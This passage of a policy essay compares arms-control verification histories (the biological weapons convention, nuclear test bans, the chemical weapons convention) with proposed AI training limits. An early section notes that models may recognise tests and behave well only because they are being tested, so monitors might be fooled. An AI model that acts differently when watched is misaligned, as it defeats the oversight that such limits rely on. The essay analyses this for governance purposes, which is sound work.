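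He therefore wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitors that read a model's written reasoning. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. Anews reports that they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems, and that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. The limits could change as safeguards and human capabilities improve.

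These are a company's proposals for industry standards, not treaty terms, and they leave the most important parts unspecified. Business Standard notes that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not say what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the later post does not settle how to enforce the limits or what role governments should have.

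A limit on perplexity does have one advantage over a cap on computation. Better algorithms make a computation cap go out of date, but they also lower a model's perplexity, so a perplexity limit would reflect part of that progress. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop before they cross the limit.

A perplexity limit misses other progress, however, because training a model to reason step by step can make it far more capable without improving its perplexity score. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The limit would have missed most of the improvement between them.

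Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently. As an invented example, suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company's system divides the passage into 130 tokens, its model scores 0.92 (120 divided by 130). If the other's divides it into 170, its model scores 0.71 and looks close to Pachocki's danger range. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's for this reason.

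This problem looks solvable. Microsoft tested one of its models on OpenAI's text, divided the same way, and reported a score of 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, which would remove the difference in token counts. Companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on. Outsiders would also need access, since InfoCom reports that they cannot currently verify OpenAI's scores.

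The monitoring milestone will be harder to write than the limit. A treaty could, for example, require a monitor to catch a set share of harmful acts that testers had planted. But Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being tested, so a good result might only show that a model had recognised the test and behaved well. If governments disagreed about whether monitoring had improved enough, an agreed limit would stay in place. Today the same disagreement restricts nobody, because developers have not agreed on a first limit.

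### Choosing a trigger for an AI treaty

A promise to regulate AI "when verification becomes feasible" would repeat the Moon Agreement's mistake. Any government that disliked the limit could say the technology was not ready, and without a named body to judge readiness, no one could settle the matter. Regular assessments by such a body would help, as long as no single party could block their publication.

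Dates are harder to dispute, but they have to suit how fast the technology changes. Pachocki warns that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If a party requested rules in December 2026 under a clause like the seabed one, the deadline would not arrive until the end of 2028. Drafters could shorten the period, but that does little good if nobody yet knows how to verify compliance.

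The safeguards model is the most promising where a verification method already exists. An AI treaty could require each state to conclude its own inspection agreement with a designated agency by a fixed date, on standard terms. A state that delayed would be visibly late without holding up the rest. The two or three states that matter most might still refuse to open their data centres before their rivals did, so inspections in those states would probably need to start on the same day.

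If any party could demand rules, the leading AI powers could not keep the subject off the agenda. But whoever gains from a missed deadline may stall, as with the terms for lifting a limit. A country with a leading developer would gain if larger training runs then became lawful, and opponents of further development would gain if the interim cap stayed. Drafters cannot remove this incentive entirely, but they can decide which side has it. Keeping the cap is safer when the danger might be irreversible, though some governments will refuse to sign a treaty on those terms.

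## When the ban came first and verification was left for later

Like the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention accepted a ban at once, but they set no date for inspections and had no agreed method for carrying them out. They have been trying to add verification since 1991, with long interruptions.

### Why the 1972 text had no inspections

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty banning possession. It left out chemical weapons, which armies had used on a large scale and would be slower to give up. That November President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable in battle and unnecessary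 for a country with nuclear weapons. In March 1971 the Soviet Union stopped demanding that a single treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons, and in August the two superpowers presented identical drafts.

The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, and inspection would also have been technically difficult. A plant that makes vaccines can make anthrax with much the same equipment, and a dangerous quantity may fit in one building. The Biological Weapons Convention also defines the banned agents by purpose. A party may not hold types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so an inspector who found a flask of anthrax would have to judge what it was for. The United States saw little military value in the weapons, so it could tolerate some risk of cheating. France objected to the lack of international control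 and stayed out until 1984.

The text has two articles on suspected breaches in place of inspections. Article V commits the parties to consult each other about any problem. Article VI lets a state complain to the United Nations Security Council and obliges every party to cooperate if the Council investigates. Britain's first draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged use. The final text leaves investigations to the Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

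Governments have seldom used either article. In 1997 Cuba called a consultative meeting to accuse the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and the meeting reached no firm conclusion. In 2022 Russia called another, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and then filed the first complaint under article VI. Two members of the Security Council voted for an investigation, three voted against, and ten abstained. Western governments considered the accusation baseless, but a government with a sound case against a permanent member would face the same procedure.

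### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text. It was expanding its weapons programme while it joined. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical company but worked on anthrax, plague and other agents for the military. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

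In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation under article V the next year but did not take the case to the Security Council, where Moscow could have blocked it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped in 1994, and the three governments never settled the terms for visiting Russia's military laboratories.

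It is hard to say whether inspections would have stopped this. Biopreparat had cover stories ready for visitors. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors with very wide powers began work in 1991, but the government did not admit to an offensive biological programme until 1995, after inspectors found that it could not explain why it had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium. Inspectors might therefore have needed years to prove a Soviet breach. They could still have made the breach harder to hide, and they would have given other governments better evidence than rumours to act on.

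### From 21 measures to a draft protocol

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange annual declarations about laboratories and disease outbreaks. The declarations were voluntary in practice, and for decades fewer than half of the parties submitted them. In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts to examine only the scientific and technical aspects of verification, which let states take part without committing themselves to a treaty.

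The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some, such as declarations, satellite photographs and monitoring of scientific publications, could be carried out from a distance. Others required access to a site, including interviews, sampling, audits of records and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts asked how well each measure could separate banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and how it would affect commercial secrets. They concluded that no measure was sufficient alone but that combinations could be useful. For example, a declaration could list a plant's fermenters, and inspectors could visit the plant to check the list.

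A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a legally binding instrument. The group negotiated from January 1995, and by the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. The text would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organization would have made short visits to a sample of declared sites, with the host government controlling access, and could have investigated suspected breaches.

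On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the draft and that changes to the text would not fix it. His government argued that the protocol would not help detect cheating, because a cheating state would leave the illegal site off its declaration, and that the visits would expose American biodefence work and company secrets. It also feared that the protocol would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment.

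Supporters of the draft replied that it was meant to make cheating harder and riskier, which it could do without making detection certain. Investigators could have gone to undeclared sites, and the host's control over access would have protected secrets. Supporters also pointed out that American negotiators had asked for many of the limits that made the visits weak. This is fair, but it does not answer the American argument. A text weakened to win consent can be too weak to justify its burdens no matter who weakened it, and some independent specialists thought this one was.

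Other states could not agree to continue negotiating without the United States. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. When it resumed in 2002, the parties agreed only to annual discussions of subjects such as national laws and codes of conduct. The Obama administration declined to revive the protocol in 2009. The parties did not take up verification again in a formal working group until 2023.

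### The working group of 2022

The 2022 review conference set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. The decision, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), called for specific measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group was to work by consensus for fifteen days a year and finish, if possible, before the end of 2025.

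The draft report's main recommendation on verification is another working group. The new group would consider inspections, compulsory declarations, investigations of suspected breaches and a possible permanent organization. It would decide by consensus and report to the review conference after next, which CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts in 2032. Even if every state accepts the plan, the parties will still be discussing what to verify sixty years after the convention opened for signature. The chairman told delegates in August 2026 that they might need to find decisions that the 2027 conference could carry out immediately.

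The group missed its target, and its December 2025 session closed without a final report, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records. Richard Guthrie, who was observing in the room, wrote for CBW Events during the session that one delegation's behaviour could mean either that it cared about the quality of the text or that it was using up time as an alternative to blocking consensus, and he could not tell which.

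By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That agreement is provisional, because any state can withdraw its agreement to a paragraph until the group adopts the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding", although President Trump had told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. A United Nations transcript shows delegates accepting a Dutch compromise on the topics for the next working group, which avoided a dispute about scope by following the headings of the convention's first article, agreed in 1972.

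The final session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some delegates were already discussing moving the work to another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol.

### Why it became harder to add checks

By the 1990s, the states that most wanted inspections had little to offer in exchange. They had already promised to give up biological weapons, so they could not make that promise conditional on verification. West Germany and Japan had kept that kind of leverage in 1970 by waiting to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

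Supporters of verification therefore had to offer something else in exchange. Many developing countries want easier access to biological technology and fewer export restrictions. Exporting countries fear this would help a state build weapons. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfer controls were still deeply contested at the August session, decades after they divided the protocol negotiators.

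The delay also gave more people secrets to protect. Genetic engineering was only beginning when governments signed the convention. By the time they negotiated the protocol, drug and biotechnology companies had valuable production strains, and a competitor could grow its own supply from a sample of a few living cells. American companies were among the strongest opponents of routine visits. Defence laboratories had their own reasons for secrecy. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Inspectors would have asked about this work, which officials said was defensive and legal.

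Consensus then allowed the United States to stop the talks alone, although the convention did not require consensus. Under article XI, amendments take effect for the states that accept them once a majority has done so, and willing states could also have signed a separate protocol. They did neither, presumably because inspections that left out the largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less. Consensus also concealed how much other opposition there was. China, Iran and Russia had disputed important parts of the draft, and after the American refusal they never had to say whether they would have signed it.

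However, the loss of leverage explains less than it seems to. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty to sign, so it would have had little to bargain with anyway. Holding out in 1972 would not have produced inspections soon, because the Soviet Union opposed them. States kept the convention's promise to negotiate a chemical weapons treaty, but it took them another twenty years. If they had delayed the biological weapons ban until they agreed on verification, they might have got a ban with inspections in the 1990s, or no ban at all.

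### What the ban achieved

Nearly 190 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and none openly claims a right to biological weapons. CBW Events calls it an underlying success that these weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit.

Some of that credit probably belongs to the drawbacks of the weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. Governments that had already lost interest in them gave up little by joining, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would have predicted. The American government still assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both deny.

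But the ban constrained even a violator. Soviet leaders had to hide their programme, so they could not openly threaten anyone with it or sell its products. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could demand that Moscow stop because the programme was illegal, not only because it was dangerous. Many parties also criminalised the weapons under their own laws, which bind companies and individuals as well as governments. None of this required inspectors, but it did little to reassure a state that suspected a determined rival of cheating.

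### The nuclear ban and its missing authority

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed the same sequence 45 years later but specified more of the later steps. Governments adopted it in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. Under article 4, a nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons before joining and then cooperate with an international authority that verifies the result. It can also join while it still has them, but it must take them out of operation immediately and, within 60 days, submit a plan for their verified and irreversible elimination. It would then negotiate the plan with the authority.

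That authority does not exist, and the treaty sets no date for designating one. If a nuclear-armed state is about to join and no authority has been designated, the United Nations Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting. This is better drafting than the Moon Agreement's because the triggering event is unmistakable and a named official has to act. The meeting might still have to create an inspectorate from nothing within weeks.

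At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the parties set the deadlines that article 4 had left to them. A state that joins with nuclear weapons has ten years to destroy them and can ask for up to five more. A state that hosts another country's weapons has 90 days to have them removed. The parties also set up an informal working group, initially led by Mexico and New Zealand, to study verification and the designation of an authority. The group had not produced a designation by the third meeting, in March 2025.

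The first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that it was to draw up an action plan for the next five years. Members stressed the need to advance a verification mechanism, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. According to an Associated Press report in WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, the 75 parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, and put off a trust fund for the same purpose. The report mentions no decision on the authority.

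Critics say that a disarmament treaty without a way to verify it is a statement of opinion. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part in the 2017 negotiations, voted against the text. Its reasons included inadequate verification and its obligations to NATO, so better inspection rules alone would probably not have changed its vote.

The drafters argue that they had nobody to negotiate the details with, because every nuclear-armed state boycotted the talks. Inspectors must check that a warhead is real before workers dismantle it, without learning how to build one, and only the states that own warheads can say what access they could allow. South Africa also offered a precedent for working out the verification method afterwards. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later checked its account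 against records and facilities.

This defence is mostly sound. The treaty's present members have no nuclear weapons, and the Agency already inspects their nuclear material, so no breach goes undetected today because the authority is missing. The lack of a biological inspectorate, by contrast, mattered from the first day. The drafters' argument is a weaker reason to keep delaying. Members could name a body and pay for its training without any nuclear-armed state. If they do not, the first nuclear-armed state to join will help design its own inspection while it still has the weapons.

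### What this suggests for an AI ban

A ban on certain AI systems would resemble the biological case more than the nuclear one, because the states it was meant to restrain would be parties to it from the start. If they signed without checks, each would immediately have reason to worry about the others. States that wanted inspections should therefore hold something back until inspections begin, such as access to advanced chips or part of their own concessions. The industry was also becoming larger and more secretive during the biological negotiations. AI companies already have many secrets to protect, so a promise to negotiate access to their data centres later will probably be harder to keep than it seems at signing.

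AI may be easier to check than biological weapons in one respect. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, while a weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building. The methods rivals would need to check each other this way are unfinished, however, and the temptation to cheat would be much stronger. Governments gave up biological weapons when many of their own officers saw little use for them, but they expect advanced AI to bring economic and military power. An AI ban also could not rely on anything like the revulsion against disease that long predated the convention. Cheating would have to be detected sooner, too. About seventeen years passed between the signing of the convention and Pasechnik's defection, and an AI developer with a secret project might need only months to gain a lasting lead.

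Refusing an unverified ban does not guarantee that states will get a better one. In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, the states negotiating on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, agreed to spend two more years on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not secure a mandate for a binding treaty and left the instrument's legal status to later recommendations. The United Nations Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of that year. These governments have neither a ban nor inspections, so they cannot yet accuse anyone of violating a commitment, as parties to the biological convention can.

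## When verification was built before the commitment took effect

Governments banned biological weapons before they had any means of checking the ban. For nuclear tests, however, they worked on detection from the 1950s and first banned the tests they could already detect. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention also tried out inspections before they finished the text. These cases are good evidence on the claim, now made about AI, that working verification helps bring about an agreement.

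### The 1963 ban and the tests it left out

A nuclear explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, and sound from an underwater explosion can cross an ocean. An explosion deep enough underground leaves only seismic waves to detect, and these look much like those of an earthquake.

In 1958 experts from eight countries met in Geneva to discuss how to distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the British delegation proposed 160 to 170 listening posts on land. The posts would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which the Soviet Union put at 20 a year and the United States at 100.

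Nobody built that network. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They and Britain then banned all but underground tests, and mentioned an end to all tests only as a goal in the treaty's preamble. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of a Norwegian seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, attributes the omission to the lack of a scientific basis for checking underground tests. But that doesn't explain why the two sides failed to compromise between three and seven inspections. Soviet leaders also regarded inspectors as likely spies.

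Testing moved underground. The largest American underground test, in 1971, released nearly five megatons. The United States also continued to fund research on detection, and by 1970 it had spent about 450 million dollars on a seismic programme begun after the Geneva meeting. It also paid for a large array in Norway, a group of linked seismometers whose combined signals make weak explosions easier to detect.

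### A limit of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the yield of underground weapon tests (the energy they release) to 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon first proposed 100, until his defence secretary insisted on 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits, so the main effect of choosing the highest was to leave the American weapons programme less constrained.

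The limit did not apply until 1976, so both governments were free to test larger warheads before then. The United States tested designs with yields two to seven times the limit. After 1976 both governments said they were keeping to the limit, although neither had ratified the treaty. President Carter preferred to pursue a complete ban, and President Reagan's government said it could not verify the limit well enough.

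To estimate a yield, seismologists first turn the recorded wave into a magnitude:

magnitude = log₁₀(A/T) + C

Here A is the largest ground movement in the first seconds of the fastest wave, the P wave, T is the time that one cycle of the wave takes, and C corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations and then find the yield, q, from a second formula:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(q) + site correction

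The constants a and b come from past explosions of known yield, most of them in Nevada. Hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs much of the wave, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same yield. The United States had known about this problem since 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

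The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a small error in the correction caused a large error in the estimated yield. Suppose that b is 0.75, close to values in the open literature, and that the Soviet site adds 0.4 to the magnitude. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 510 kilotons without a correction, and 280 with half the proper correction. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the American accusations of "likely" Soviet violations between 1981 and 1990.

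The measurements also had random error, which officials described as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of the measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might be as large as 300. But a country that exploded 300 kilotons had less than a one-in-40 chance of getting a reading of 150 or below, and it could not know beforehand whether it would get one. Seismologists could also reduce the error by combining different kinds of wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z), so three methods that each have a factor of two give a combined factor of about 1.5.

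An error in the site correction would bias the yield estimate for every Soviet test in the same direction, so more measurements would not have corrected it. For that, the Americans needed the true yields of some Soviet explosions. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, covering two tests from each distinct testing area, but only after the parties had ratified it. The United States wouldn't ratify because it doubted the measurements, and it couldn't get the data that would have improved them until it ratified. Deferred commitments should therefore make such data due at signature.

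### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to measure Soviet tests on site by a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The American government claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock. But an error of only one metre in the distance between the cable and the bomb changes an estimate near the limit by about 50 kilotons.

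In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once*, 34 American technicians were already at the Soviet site that June.

In Nevada, the American cables measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been a violation. American officials said the test was within the limit, and the Soviet news agency announced that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. The cable readings were within the method's stated error, but the United States had been treating similar readings of Soviet tests as evidence of cheating.

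Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used two kinds of seismic wave to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, close to the on-site results reported in newspapers. The experiment also showed how geology affects seismic signals. One small Norwegian array recorded the Nevada test at magnitude 5.1 and the Soviet one at 6.9, a signal about 63 times stronger from an explosion of similar size. That array receives signals from Kazakhstan unusually well, so the average difference between the sites was much smaller.

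The Norwegian institute had found that a wave called Lg, which travels through the Earth's crust, provided a better measure. Ringdal and colleagues compared Lg and P waves from past Soviet tests and found that explosions in the southern part of the site had produced especially large P waves. Tests there were among those that had aroused the most suspicion.

The two governments signed new verification protocols in June 1990 that allowed on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September. By then the American government had dropped the phrase "likely violation" from its annual report. The treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion.

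The experiment got both militaries used to having foreign technicians at their most secret sites. Its method was of little use for verifying a complete ban, because it required drilling a hole beside the bomb, and a state testing in secret would not allow that. A complete ban required a worldwide seismic network, which scientists had been designing since 1976.

### Twenty years of trials without a treaty

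In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its task was to specify a network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data. It did not have to decide whether a test ban was desirable or whether a particular event was a nuclear test. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War could therefore keep meeting after American, British and Soviet talks on a complete test ban lapsed in 1980.

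The group's first report, in 1978, described a system of more than 50 stations. It then ran three worldwide trials, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Trial | Who took part | Data exchanged | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries, three data centres | Basic readings, such as a wave's arrival time | Equipment and procedures needed common standards |
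| April to June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries, four data centres | Readings and recordings of the waves themselves | One data centre would work better than several |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | More than 50 countries, one data centre | Continuous recordings from the main stations, others on request | The full system could run every day for years |

In the first trial, countries sent their readings over the telegraph network of the world's weather services. Soviet delegates had been reluctant to exchange full recordings, which reveal much more. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, their ambassador proposed exchanging them. The second trial would have been far less useful without that change.

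The second trial went well enough to expose weaknesses. The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) records that about half of the stations were in or near Europe and few were in Africa and South America. Analysts failed to match more than half of the 65,000 reported signals to any event, and a fifth of the signals arrived late. The four centres were supposed to produce the same list of events, but only about 40 per cent of the events on the final lists had been reported by all four.

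The group therefore planned the third trial around a single centre in Arlington, Virginia. Main stations would send data continuously, and auxiliary stations would help locate events on request. According to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament, the trial had 43 main and 87 auxiliary stations in its second year. NORSAR (1996), the Norwegian institute, concluded that arrays in places with little background noise would be the most valuable main stations. Its own scientists had shown that an array a few kilometres across could automatically locate an event, which had previously required a network of stations surrounding the event. In December 1988, one such array in Norway had detected a Soviet test of only about 0.2 kilotons.

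Talks on a complete ban began in January 1994, and the negotiators adopted most of this design. The treaty provides for 50 main and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, along with stations that detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. The Arlington centre's software and some of the group's members went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna.

The treaty also keeps the group's division of labour, in which the organisation in Vienna supplies data and analysis and each government decides for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. States that would never let an international official declare them in breach could accept this arrangement. But it favours states with their own seismologists, because the others have to rely on someone else's judgement.

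### A working network for a treaty not in force

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The states that signed it created a temporary organization in Vienna, known as CTBTO, to build the verification network before the treaty takes effect. CTBTO says it had nine staff in March 1997. By July 2025 it had 340 staff from 92 countries, according to CTBTO (2025).

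The complete network will have 337 facilities, including 16 laboratories. The organization had certified 303 facilities by November 2021, and NORSAR (2025) still put the number of stations at about 300.

The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield below one kiloton. Ringdal and colleagues also credit it with detecting the Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998, although seismologists found no signal from two very small explosions that India announced on 13 May. A state might also muffle a small test by exploding it in a large underground cavity, and the United States has accused Russia of tests too small for the network to confirm or rule out. But a country could hardly develop a new thermonuclear weapon without tests that the network would detect.

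The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel. India had refused to join and objected to being pressured in this way. It blocked consensus in Geneva and has never signed. At the end of 2025, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

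The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that the United States could not detect the smallest tests and might one day need to test its own ageing warheads. More monitoring stations could have addressed only the first objection. The network has improved greatly since then, and the Senate has not voted again. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

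The seismic network works, but because the treaty is not in force, nobody can ask for an on-site inspection to confirm what it detects. An inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. The organization trains inspectors and holds exercises but can't send anyone to a suspected test site.

### The chemical weapons promise

Each party to the Biological Weapons Convention undertakes in article IX to "continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on banning chemical weapons. This duty to negotiate has no deadline, like the one in the disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The biological convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened in January 1993, almost 21 years later.

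The United States and the Soviet Union both had large stockpiles of chemical weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected foreign inspectors. In 1984 the American government proposed inspections "anywhere, anytime", with no right to refuse. Many observers thought it expected the Soviet Union to say no. In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted the principle, and the Americans then had second thoughts about giving inspectors access to any site they chose. By 1991 the United States was proposing weaker rules.

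Technical work had started much earlier. Finland began a research project in the early 1970s on how laboratories could identify traces of chemical weapons, and published its methods for any government to use. From 1988, many governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants. They learned which records an inspector needs to see, how long a visit takes and which questions expose a company's secrets.

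Britain practised the harder kind of visit, a short-notice inspection of a military site that another state suspects. Its teams tried covering equipment, letting inspectors choose rooms at random and limiting what they could sample. The trials helped produce the rules on "managed access", which let the host protect unrelated secrets if it makes every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. Under the convention, the executive council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so the accused state can't block one merely by preventing a majority from supporting it.

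Chemical companies helped write the rules that would apply to them under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments met representatives of the world's chemical industry in Canberra in 1989, and the main American trade association supported the treaty. The companies did not want to be associated with poison gas, and they wanted a say in the rules. The negotiators sorted chemicals into three lists by danger and commercial use, so that a plant making a common industrial chemical would face fewer checks than one handling a nerve agent.

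The political changes were at least as important. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, killing thousands of people in Halabja in March 1988. As the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making the weapons and destroy most of their stocks. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition troops had to prepare for an Iraqi gas attack. That May, President Bush dropped his demand that the United States keep a small stockpile until every state capable of making the weapons had joined the treaty. Negotiators finished the text in 1992.

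The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states and entered into force in April 1997. The United States ratified it four days beforehand. Its government wanted a seat on the first executive council, and its chemical companies faced trade restrictions if it stayed outside. A delay by the US Senate would have hurt mainly the United States, whereas under the test ban's rule it could have held up the whole treaty.

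The convention has 193 parties, and in 2023 inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. It therefore passes all four tests of fulfilment, although its verification system is less effective at detecting hidden weapons than at confirming declared ones. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and Western governments hold Russia responsible for nerve-agent attacks in 2018 and 2020. No state has ever requested a short-notice inspection, a measure that took a long time to negotiate.

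Article IX kept the subject on the agenda, but it is hard to show that it led to an earlier treaty. The superpowers left the article unfulfilled for 15 years without legal consequence, then moved quickly for other reasons.

### Whether verification brings agreement

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that effective verification "could be a catalyst for international agreements" and that it has been one before. The test bans and the chemical treaty give this idea some support.

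| Case | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 partial test ban | Governments banned the tests they could already detect | Distrust of inspectors helped to keep underground tests out |
| 1974 threshold treaty | The Senate approved it three months after the new protocols | Both sides said they had kept the limit for 14 years without them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Trials showed how hosts could protect their secrets | The superpowers had changed policy before negotiators settled the hardest inspection rules |
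| 1996 comprehensive test ban | A tested design let negotiators finish in under three years | The network works, but the treaty is not in force |

Critics of the claim say that governments use doubts about verification as a pretext for avoiding limits they don't want. Van der Vink and Paine make this case against the Reagan and first Bush administrations. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a test ban, but much of their evidence comes from officials. Soon after leaving the Pentagon in 1988, Frank Gaffney wrote that some colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues", because time spent on it would delay a complete ban.

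The government's conduct fits his account. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and Moscow seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no data from there. After the new protocols removed the government's objection to the threshold treaty, the Bush administration said it could not consider further limits until it had observed how the protocols worked, for a period it did not define. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on testing over the president's opposition. Verification had improved by then, but the Cold War had also ended and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

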